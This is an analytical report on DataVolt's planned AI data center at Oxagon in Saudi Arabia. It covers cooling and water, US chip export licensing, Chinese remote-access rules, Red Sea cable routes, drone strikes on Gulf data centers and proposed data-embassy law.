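The figure of 50 kilowatts per rack may already be too low. Nvidia's dense rack systems have drawn more than 100 kilowatts each since 2024, and Nebius plans to install Nvidia equipment at Oxagon. The figure could be an average that includes storage and network racks, or DataVolt could spread the chips over more racks. Oxagon has described the first phase as modular, with room to change rack density and cooling later. That flexibility will be useful if DataVolt has to order cooling equipment before its tenants have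 chosen their chips.

LG hopes to supply much of the equipment (LG, 2025). Its chief executive, William Cho, signed the memorandum of understanding in Riyadh on 2 September 2025 with Nanda and Shaker Group, which makes and distributes LG air conditioners in Saudi Arabia. The memorandum covers cooling for the data centers that DataVolt is developing, and LG mentioned large chillers and coolant distribution units. LG also hopes to offer systems that reuse waste heat, and suggested that its sister companies might provide batteries or help build and run the sites.

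In the same month as the memorandum, LG asked the Saudi government for support in supplying the cooling at Oxagon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Discusses Cooling Solution Collaboration for Neom City with Saudi Government*. MEED still mentioned only the memorandum when construction began almost a year later, and neither company appears to have announced an order since.

Summer temperatures on this coast can exceed 40°C, and air-cooled chillers use more electricity as the air gets hotter. Cooling towers use less electricity because they evaporate water, but the region has very little fresh water. At a typical 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the towers would evaporate about 4,300 cubic meters a day for the first 100 MW and about 65,000 for the full campus.

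Neom would have to get that water by desalinating seawater, and it has been canceling desalination plants. MEED's *Neom cancels major desalination project* (March 2026) reported that Neom had dropped its plan for a plant near Duba that would have produced 150,000 cubic meters a day. In 2024, Enowa confirmed the cancellation of a larger plant at Oxagon, which would have produced 500,000 cubic meters a day in its first phase. Desalinating 65,000 cubic meters a day would take only about 10 MW, so energy is a minor problem, but somebody would have to pay for the plant.

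Seawater cooling, which Nanda has said the campus will use, avoids most of this. DataVolt would pump water in from the Red Sea, run it through heat exchangers and return it a few degrees warmer, without consuming any fresh water. Even in summer the sea near Oxagon stays at around 30°C, and many liquid-cooled chips now tolerate coolant at 40°C or more, so the site might need its chillers only for part of the load. This would bring the overheads closer to Atomarine's 1.1 and reduce the wind and solar capacity required.

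Salt water corrodes ordinary metals, and shellfish and algae clog the pipes, so the heat exchangers need expensive materials and regular cleaning. If the water returned to the sea 7°C warmer, the first 100 MW would need about 3.5 cubic meters of seawater per second, and the full campus more than 50, the flow of a small river. The warm discharge could damage coral reefs in the northern Red Sea, so DataVolt would have to place the outlet carefully. The discharge is manageable for 100 MW but could limit how much of the campus seawater can cool.

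## Whether it can get American chips

DataVolt can build at Oxagon without US permission, but its tenants need that permission to install the best AI chips there. They will probably get it for the first 100 MW. Approval for the full campus is less certain, because it would need at least 13 times as many chips as the United States has publicly approved for Humain. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a license for any chips at Oxagon.

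### Why the chips need a license

American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but US export rules also cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A server full of Nvidia chips therefore needs a US license to enter Saudi Arabia even if it never passes through the United States. The rules affect Oxagon because Nebius plans to install Nvidia systems there.

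Exporting advanced American chips to Saudi Arabia requires a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The bureau sorts countries into groups, and Saudi Arabia is in one of the groups subject to this requirement.

The United Arab Emirates used to face the same requirement, but under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, its government and approved companies can buy advanced chips without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, and that the Commerce Department cited the Emirates' support for the war against Iran and their trade with the United States. Customers that want American chips in the Gulf with the least paperwork now have a good reason to choose Abu Dhabi.

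### Who applies, and on what conditions

The exporter normally applies, which in practice means the company selling the chips or the servers. For Nebius's part of Oxagon, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Nebius orders the servers and tells the seller where they will stand and who will use them.
2. The seller applies to the bureau, naming the buyer, the site and the end users.
3. The bureau reviews the application, usually with the State, Defense and Energy departments.
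4. The bureau refuses the license or grants it, often with conditions on security and reporting.
5. After delivery, the companies report as the license requires. They may need another license if the chips change hands or the customers change.

If DataVolt is only the landlord, it doesn't have to apply for its tenants' chips. But it controls the fences, the doors and probably much of the staff, so Nebius could hardly meet security conditions without its help. If DataVolt or Humain bought the chips and rented them out, that company would be the buyer on the application.

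The US government has published very little about the conditions it sets for Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for Humain and says the bureau will monitor compliance, but does not list the requirements. Such conditions typically cover guards and access to the halls, customer checks, and regular chip counts.

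A political agreement doesn't guarantee a quick license. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, partly to help it get Nvidia chips, and both companies later complained that approvals were slow, according to Fortune (2025). The Commerce Department announced its approval for G42 in November 2025, 19 months after the investment. If Nebius waited that long after its October 2026 agreement, it would get approval in May 2028, well after the first halls are supposed to open.

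### The 2025 agreement and Humain's allowance

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in Washington on 19 November 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, officiated, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). The two governments said the partnership would use the kingdom's land, energy and location to serve local, regional and global demand, which fits DataVolt's plan to sell compute abroad.

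The State Department said the partnership includes "the supply of advanced semiconductors", along with AI infrastructure, applications and investment, according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The House Republican Policy Committee also mentions safeguards for US technology. But the governments did not announce how many chips the kingdom could buy, and Nanda declined to give details of the terms when Martin asked in September 2026. The agreement shows that both governments want the trade, but it does not appear to replace the licenses.

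The only published quantity for Saudi Arabia comes from an approval the Commerce Department announced the same day. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Humain and G42 could each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department specified "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, a high-end Blackwell model, so Humain can presumably use part of the allowance for other chips.

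Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The approval covered less than 6% of that number.

The table converts chips into megawatts using two figures. Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain announced a program with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, which works out to 3.1 kilowatts per chip. Racks of GB300s draw closer to 2 kilowatts per chip before overheads.

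| | Chips at 3.1 kW each | Chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, up to 50 MW | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| First 100 MW | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| First phase, 360 MW | 116,000 | 180,000 |
| Campus, 1.5 GW | 480,000 | 750,000 |

Humain's whole allowance would therefore fill between 70 and 109 MW, about the size of the first part of Oxagon. (Nvidia also sells a unit called the GB300 that contains two of these chips. If the Commerce Department was counting those, the allowance is twice as large.)

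Humain's published allowance of 35,000 chips may not include any for Oxagon, because Humain has other uses for them. Its October program would take 27,000, starting in late 2026, and it had earlier planned a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s with Elon Musk's xAI. If the two don't overlap, they add up to about 45,000, which is more than the allowance. Either Humain expects further approvals or it has received some that nobody has announced.

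On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system with AMD's MI355X chips was running in Saudi Arabia. It serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A Saudi company has therefore obtained advanced American chips and is using them to serve customers abroad, which is useful evidence that DataVolt could do the same. It is weaker evidence for Nebius, which is a different buyer and would probably need its own license.

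### The rule on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, US law generally let a company headquartered in China rent advanced chips over the internet, though the company needed a license to buy the same chips, even for use in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the license requirement to November 2023. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

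A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed much of that gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia. The bureau will consider applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The text refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

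The threshold for a "significant" amount is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the values it is working on. Nvidia rates each GB300-generation chip at about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives 60,000 units, so about 200 chips, or three racks, would reach the threshold. It would take more than 570 of the older H200 chips, which an earlier bureau rule places below 21,000 units each.

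Nebius might have 16,000 to 25,000 chips at Oxagon, so renting about 1% of them to Chinese companies could be enough to require a license. Several details make the limit tighter still:

- The bureau counts linked data centers together. If Nebius ran Oxagon and its European sites as one system, it might have to add up the Chinese use of all of them.
- Indirect access counts. A Chinese company could rent from a startup that rents from Nebius, which rents from DataVolt, and the chips would still be serving a Chinese company.
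- A later change of customers counts too. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a license.

DataVolt could therefore become responsible for a license even though it never bought a chip. It will probably want leases that ban such customers, require tenants to check who owns their customers, and let it inspect the records. These checks are inconvenient, but a cloud company that sells to large Western customers should be able to manage them. Nebius shouldn't fall under the rule as a customer. It used to be the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex, but it sold the Russian business in 2024 and has its headquarters in Amsterdam.

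The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so a Chinese retailer could still use Oxagon for that purpose without triggering the new requirement. Chinese AI labs would need a license to train large models above the threshold.

The commercial loss is hard to estimate. Nanda wants to sell all 1.5 GW abroad, and Chinese developers are among the few foreign customers who might want hundreds of megawatts. Without them, DataVolt depends more on American and European cloud companies, which can also build at home. The rule may also bring new competition. Data centers elsewhere that already serve Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue without risking future export restrictions, and some may look for other customers instead.

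But the rule makes some of Oxagon's rivals less attractive by extending the license requirement to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion.

| Location | Whether a non-Chinese tenant's chips need a license |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No, for approved companies |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, but US companies are exempt if they meet reporting conditions |
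| Finland, United Kingdom | Generally no |

Saudi Arabia now competes on roughly equal terms with Southeast Asia for a tenant like Nebius, but not for an American tenant. It is still at a disadvantage to the Emirates and most of Europe. The bureau has threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, so one careless operator elsewhere in Saudi Arabia could make it harder for Oxagon to get chips.

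The terms could change before the site opens, because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

### What Congress might add

Lawmakers want to go further. Hancock reports that in mid-November 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass a group of chip bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for export controls in the annual defense bill. Congress was still weighing such controls on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

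Of the three bills that Hancock names, the Chip Security Act would probably affect Oxagon most. It would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. An honest operator with all its chips on one site should find this easy, and the requirement might help Oxagon, since officials could check that the chips were still there. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China and other adversaries, the MATCH Act deals mainly with chipmaking machines, and neither is aimed at Saudi Arabia.

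An analyst quoted by Hancock said Congress "has limited direct power here" because the executive branch issues the licenses. That is true of individual shipments, but Congress wrote the law the bureau works under and could change it. DataVolt's later phases would need chips well into the 2030s, under presidents and Congresses whose views nobody can know yet.

### DataVolt's suppliers and the Supermicro deal

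Nanda told Martin that DataVolt does "not anticipate any challenges getting the chips we need". He also promised that the company's data centers would use no Chinese components, supply chain or technology.

The promise should help with licensing, because US officials worry about Chinese equipment in the same building as advanced chips. It may also be expensive, because China makes most of the world's lithium batteries and much of its electrical equipment, and DataVolt needs a lot of both. The cooling memorandum with LG is consistent with the policy. But Nanda was talking about suppliers, while the November rule is about customers, and he does not appear to have promised as clearly to turn away Chinese tenants. Martin notes that Chinese technology companies are eager to do business in the kingdom.

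Nanda's confidence seems reasonable for the first 100 MW, because Washington has publicly backed Saudi AI, American chips are already running in the country, and Nebius is an established Nvidia customer. His confidence is harder to share for the whole campus, especially because he declined to discuss the terms that would show how many chips Saudi Arabia can expect.

Nvidia may also become more careful. Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive, left in November 2026 after building close relationships with Gulf leaders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its existing Gulf contracts, focus more on checking how customers use the chips, and announce fewer new deals. Mohammed Soliman said the ties were "solid and institutional" because they rested on agreements between governments.

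In May 2025, around the time of President Trump's visit to Riyadh, the American server maker Supermicro announced a partnership with DataVolt worth about $20 billion over several years. Supermicro was to supply racks of AI servers and liquid cooling for DataVolt's campuses, beginning in Saudi Arabia. At $25–27 million per megawatt, $20 billion would equip 740–800 MW, or about half of the Oxagon campus.

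Neither DataVolt nor Supermicro appears to have announced a firm order under their partnership as of early December 2026. DataVolt could hardly have paid for one, as it was still arranging finance for a $1 billion building. Nebius designs its own servers, so it is unlikely to need Supermicro's for its half of the first 100 MW. The $20 billion is best read as the most DataVolt might buy if it became a cloud company as well as a landlord. Supermicro, as the exporter, would then have to apply for the licenses.

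### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the exports want Gulf states to build their AI industries on American technology. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the approvals as part of a policy he calls "Compute Diplomacy". A country that buys Nvidia chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier later. The United States can also set new conditions each time the country replaces its chips. DataVolt's refusal to use Chinese equipment is a small example of the influence supporters hope for.

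Washington also has a financial interest in the November agreements, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) links to $600 billion in promised Saudi investment in the United States.

Opponents worry most about China. Some national security experts, speaking to Fortune or in public, have pointed out that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China to transfer defense technology, and that Saudi companies, including Humain's part-owner Aramco, openly use Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's. The defense agreements are the more serious concern, because running a Chinese model on an American chip in Saudi Arabia doesn't give China the chip. Saudi companies' use of Chinese models does suggest, though, that buying American hardware won't tie the kingdom to American AI as closely as supporters hope.

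At Oxagon, smuggling is probably a smaller risk than Chinese companies renting the chips through intermediaries. The chips would sit in heavy, liquid-cooled racks on a single site, where inspectors could count them. Renting them would be much easier, and the November rule will prevent this only if tenants find out who owns their customers.

Opponents also object to placing strategically important computing power in another country, whose government could restrict access to it or use it as leverage. The United States can withhold the next generation of chips, but it can't easily take back those it has already delivered. This objection is weak at 100 MW, which is less than a tenth of the capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, but much stronger at 1.5 GW. A US government could therefore license the first part of Oxagon and refuse most of the rest without contradicting itself.

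## Data cables and physical security on the Red Sea coast

Oxagon is well placed to sell compute to Europe but not Asia, because its cables to Europe run north through Egypt, while those to Asia have to pass Yemen, where Houthi attacks and permit disputes have delayed repairs for months. The site is much farther from Iran than the Amazon data centers that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026, though still within range. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let foreign customers keep their data under their own country's law, but does not appear to have adopted it.

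### Capacity and delay

Buyers abroad will want to know how much data the cables can carry, how long a signal takes to arrive, and what happens when a cable breaks.

Capacity is the smallest of these problems, because text needs little bandwidth. If the first 100 MW held 50,000 chips and each produced a generous 10,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) per second, the text would come to 16 gigabits per second. Even if encryption and addressing multiplied that by fifty, the traffic would be 0.8 terabits per second (Tbps), and a single modern subsea cable can carry 100 Tbps or more. Video and training data need more bandwidth, but a petabyte of training data would take only about 22 hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

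Delay depends mostly on distance. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a 4,000 km route adds 20 milliseconds (ms) each way, or 40 ms round trip. The route lengths below are rough estimates, and equipment along the way would make real delays somewhat longer.

| From Oxagon to | Route | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille, through Egypt | 4,000 km | 40 ms |
| Frankfurt, through Egypt | 5,000 km | 50 ms |
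| Mumbai, past Yemen | 5,500 km | 55 ms |
| New York, through Egypt and Europe | 11,000 km | 110 ms |
| Mumbai, through Europe and around Africa | 24,000 km | 240 ms |

These delays matter little for most AI work. During training, the chips constantly exchange results inside the building, and only the training data and the finished model have to cross the sea. A chatbot often takes half a second or more to begin its answer, so few users would notice another 40 ms. An AI agent that sent 500 requests to a computer in Europe, one after another, would take 20 seconds longer, which hardly matters in a job that takes an hour.

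Spoken conversation is harder because people typically leave a gap of about 200 ms between turns, and sending data to New York and back would take more than half of that time. Oxagon would also be a poor location for controlling robots or trading shares in Europe. It would be poorly suited to sharing a single training run with a European site too, unless the two sites rarely had to exchange results.

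NEOM advertises "low-latency compute" over cables to Europe and Africa. The claim is fair for Europe, but a data center in Finland could reach Frankfurt in about half the time, so low latency isn't a reason to choose Oxagon.

### The cables near Neom

The nearest landing point is Duba, a port town just south of Oxagon. Five cables land there or plan to.

| Cable | Where it leads from Duba | Design capacity | Status |
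|---|---|---|---|
| 2Africa | Egypt and the Mediterranean | Over 180 Tbps in the Mediterranean | Core complete, southern Red Sea section unbuilt |
| Saudi Vision | Jeddah, Yanbu, and Haql on the Jordanian border | 288 Tbps | Landed |
| Africa-1 | Egypt and France, and south to East Africa and Pakistan | 96 Tbps | Landed, completion on hold in March 2026 |
| Mobily Red Sea Cable | Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt | Unclear | Active or under construction in 2026 |
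| Raman | Jordan, and south to Oman and India | Unclear | On hold in March 2026 |

Data Center Dynamics' *Mobily lands Africa-1 subsea cable in Duba, Saudi Arabia* is the main source for the cable landings. *Capacity* reports that the Saudi Vision cable has 16 fiber pairs at 18 Tbps each. Telecom Egypt says the Mobily cable gives Saudi traffic a way to reach other systems that land in Egypt.

2Africa is probably the most useful of the five for Oxagon. Meta announced in *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025) that the core of the system was complete, but did not mention the gap off Yemen. A Meta spokesperson attributed the gap to operational factors, regulatory concerns and geopolitical risk, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025). The gap doesn't affect traffic from Duba to Europe. That traffic comes ashore at Ras Ghareb, on Egypt's Red Sea coast, and crosses to Port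 Said by either of two land routes, according to The Egyptian Gazette's *Completion of 2Africa consortium milestone for global connectivity*.

Oxagon's European routes therefore meet in Egypt. Over 90% of data traffic between Europe and Asia passes through the country, according to research cited in Hancock (2026), *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race to control the data*. State-controlled Telecom Egypt has ten land crossings in service and is adding four in Sinai, so one broken cable on land shouldn't stop the traffic. But customers have few ways to avoid Egypt, which lets Telecom Egypt charge high prices. Data Center Dynamics' *Egypt’s submarine cable stranglehold* cites a report that the company had collected at least $369 million for letting 12 cables cross the country.

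One alternative route would go through Jordan and Israel to Google's Blue cable. *The Blue and Raman Cable Systems Stand Out* (Brodsky, 2021) describes Blue as linking Israel with Greece, Italy and France. This route depends on cooperation between Saudi Arabia and Israel, which have no diplomatic relations. Google also told Bloomberg in 2025 that the combined Blue-Raman project was late.

STC, a Saudi telecom company that the PIF controls, is planning another. Its $800 million SilkLink project would lay 4,500 km of fiber across Syria to the Mediterranean port of Tartus, with connections to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. Hancock reports that STC announced the project in February 2026 and that the first phase should start within 18 to 24 months. In 2010, STC joined Jordanian, Syrian and Turkish companies in an earlier land cable from Jeddah to Istanbul through Damascus, but it was short-lived.

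STC and the Qatari company Ooredoo are building a 1,931 km overland cable route from Jeddah through Riyadh toward Oman. It should be ready around February 2027 and would let traffic from Oxagon to Asia reach the Indian Ocean without passing Yemen or the Strait of Hormuz. If it opens on time, it could help Nanda's export plan more than any of the unfinished Red Sea cables.

As of early December 2026, neither Neom nor DataVolt appears to have published which cables will serve the campus or how many separate fiber routes will connect it to Duba. If there is only one route, an excavator could cut off the site by digging up a single trench, even with five cables available.

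### The cuts of September 2025

On 6 September 2025 Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud that cut cables in the Red Sea might delay their traffic through the Middle East. *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025), by Kentik, which monitors internet traffic, identified four damaged systems: SMW4, IMEWE, EIG and FALCON. The leading theory was that a ship's anchor had caught them.

Internet users in India, Pakistan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had problems, as did customers of the Emirati operators Du and Etisalat, according to Techzine's *Red Sea network cable snag causes Azure delays* (2025). Microsoft recovered quickly by rerouting its traffic. It said the same day that it no longer detected any Azure problems, according to Barton's *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut* (2025).

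The repairs were much slower. Mauldin (2026), in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, reports that three of the cables were out for five months and that the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. In 2024, a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor across three cables, which took six months to fix. A repair ship needs a permit to enter the waters and then has to stay still while it works, which makes it an easy target. *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (Subsea Cables, 2026), an industry blog post, reports that talks between Oman and the Houthis on sparing repair ships collapsed after an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister.

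Accounts differ on where the 2025 break happened. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks placed the SMW4 and IMEWE failures near Jeddah, while Mauldin discusses the break as part of the trouble off Yemen. The long wait for repairs fits Yemen better, since Saudi Arabia has little reason to keep repair ships away from Jeddah.

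Both places are hundreds of kilometers south of Oxagon, so a similar cut would leave its direct route to Europe intact. Customers in India and East Africa would notice longer delays. Training an AI model for an Indian company could continue almost as before, but a voice service for Indian users might become unpleasantly slow if its traffic had to go around Africa. Some Asian traffic would probably also move onto land routes across Saudi Arabia and compete with Oxagon for capacity on the cables through Egypt.

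A break between Duba and Egypt would be more serious for Oxagon but would probably be repaired sooner. Saudi Arabia and Egypt control those waters, and repairs in friendly waters usually take weeks. Until then, the campus could use another of the northern cables if its tenants had already bought capacity on it.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The war that began on 28 February 2026 reached the region's data centers within a day. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The outages affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps.

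*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, but nobody has shown that the strikes affected it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later named the regional facilities of 18 American companies, including Microsoft and Google, as "legitimate targets", according to Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*.

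More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. AWS had told clients to move their data elsewhere and had given no date for finishing repairs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost data permanently.

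Permanent data loss is a smaller danger for an AI data center than for a bank's, because customers can keep copies of their work elsewhere. A saved copy of a large model in training might be 10 terabytes, which would take about 13 minutes to send to Europe over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Losing the chips is the bigger worry, since they cost more than the building and replacing them might require a new US license.

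Data centers are hard to protect because their chillers and generators stand outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site offline. Oxagon's planned seawater cooling would need fewer chillers, but its pumps and intake pipes would also be exposed. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that data centers built in the Middle East may need missile defense. The Emirates have considered putting theirs underground, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

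### Insurers, investors and tenants

Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described higher premiums, wider exclusions and cancellations at short notice. The 1,900% increase reported by Semafor made cover in the Gulf twenty times as expensive. If war cover for DataVolt's $1 billion building had cost an assumed 0.05% of its value a year, or $500,000, the same increase would bring it to $10 million, though a site on the Red Sea may be cheaper to insure than one on the Gulf. DataVolt could absorb that from a full building, which might earn $120 million a year in net rent. A refusal of cover would be a bigger problem, because banks rarely lend against a building that nobody will insure.

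The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its Middle East investments after an attack damaged one of its sites there, according to AI Directory's *Pure Data Centre Group pauses Middle East investments after attack damage*. Gary Wojtaszek, who runs the company, said on CNBC that large new investments would have to wait for calmer conditions, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. The Journal reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Emirates' planned 5 GW campus, but did not establish that the attacks were the reason.

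Other companies carried on after the attacks. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock that local demand remained very strong because some data cannot legally leave the country where it originates. Local demand does little to help a developer that wants to sell only to customers abroad. DataVolt's construction start and its agreement with Nebius are better evidence for Oxagon, since both came after the attacks, but Nebius has not yet committed to much.

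### Oxagon compared with the Persian Gulf

Oxagon is roughly 1,200 km from the nearest part of Iran, while Abu Dhabi and Bahrain are 200–250 km from the Iranian coast. An attack drone flying at 185 km/h would need more than six hours to reach Oxagon and a little over an hour to reach Abu Dhabi. The extra time gives air defenses a much better chance to find and shoot down drones. Distance helps less against ballistic missiles, which cover 1,200 km in minutes.

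The Houthis are the other threat. Oxagon is about 1,500 km from their territory in northern Yemen, but they have fired drones and missiles at the Israeli port of Eilat, which is farther away in the same direction. As of early December 2026, no major news organization appears to have reported a strike on a data center in Saudi Arabia. Oxagon is probably safer than Abu Dhabi or Bahrain but less safe than Finland or Texas.

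The risk of attack could also depend on the data center's tenants. If Iran chose its targets partly for their military use, as Fars claimed, a campus that served the US armed forces would be more likely to be attacked than one that trained models for European companies.

Oxagon's advantage in cables is clearer. Cables inside the Persian Gulf leave through the Strait of Hormuz, where they lie close together in Omani waters. In March, Mauldin found only one of the region's five repair ships inside the Gulf, and in August Hancock reported that cable-laying ships still couldn't get in. Most of the Emirates' cables avoid the strait by landing at Fujairah, but their traffic to Europe still usually has to pass Yemen, while Oxagon's doesn't.

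### Whose law applies to customers' data

Data held in Saudi Arabia normally falls under Saudi law, even if it belongs to a foreigner, and Saudi authorities could demand access to it. The law of the customer's home country often applies too. For example, European data protection rules still apply to personal data sent abroad, so a European company would need safeguards in its contracts before sending such data to Oxagon. The cloud provider's home country may add a third set of rules, since US courts can order American providers to hand over data they control anywhere in the world.

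These overlaps matter a great deal to hospitals, banks and governments but little to a company training a model on public text, although that company may worry about who could get hold of the finished model.

Saudi Arabia's proposed solution is the "data embassy", a data center in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017 (Reed Smith, *A new framework for data embassies*). On 14 April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to businesses (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025).

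The draft describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use. In an extended hub, a company would run the data center under the foreign country's law. A virtual hub would probably suit Oxagon best, because an ordinary cloud provider could keep its customers' content under the law of an approved foreign country without needing a separate building for each country.

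The regulator's consultation closed on 14 May 2025. The law would take effect 60 days after publication, but Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* reported in December 2025 that there was still no final text. Across Africa News' blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* described the draft as still under review in June 2026, and nobody appears to have announced its adoption since.

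Even if the law passes, foreign customers would rely on the Saudi state to respect it, because the state would still control the land, power supply and police. Estonia could trust Luxembourg partly because both belong to the European Union, whose courts can hold them to their obligations. Saudi Arabia would have to earn that trust in other ways, and its first data embassy customers may well be friendly governments rather than the European companies that Oxagon's cables serve best.
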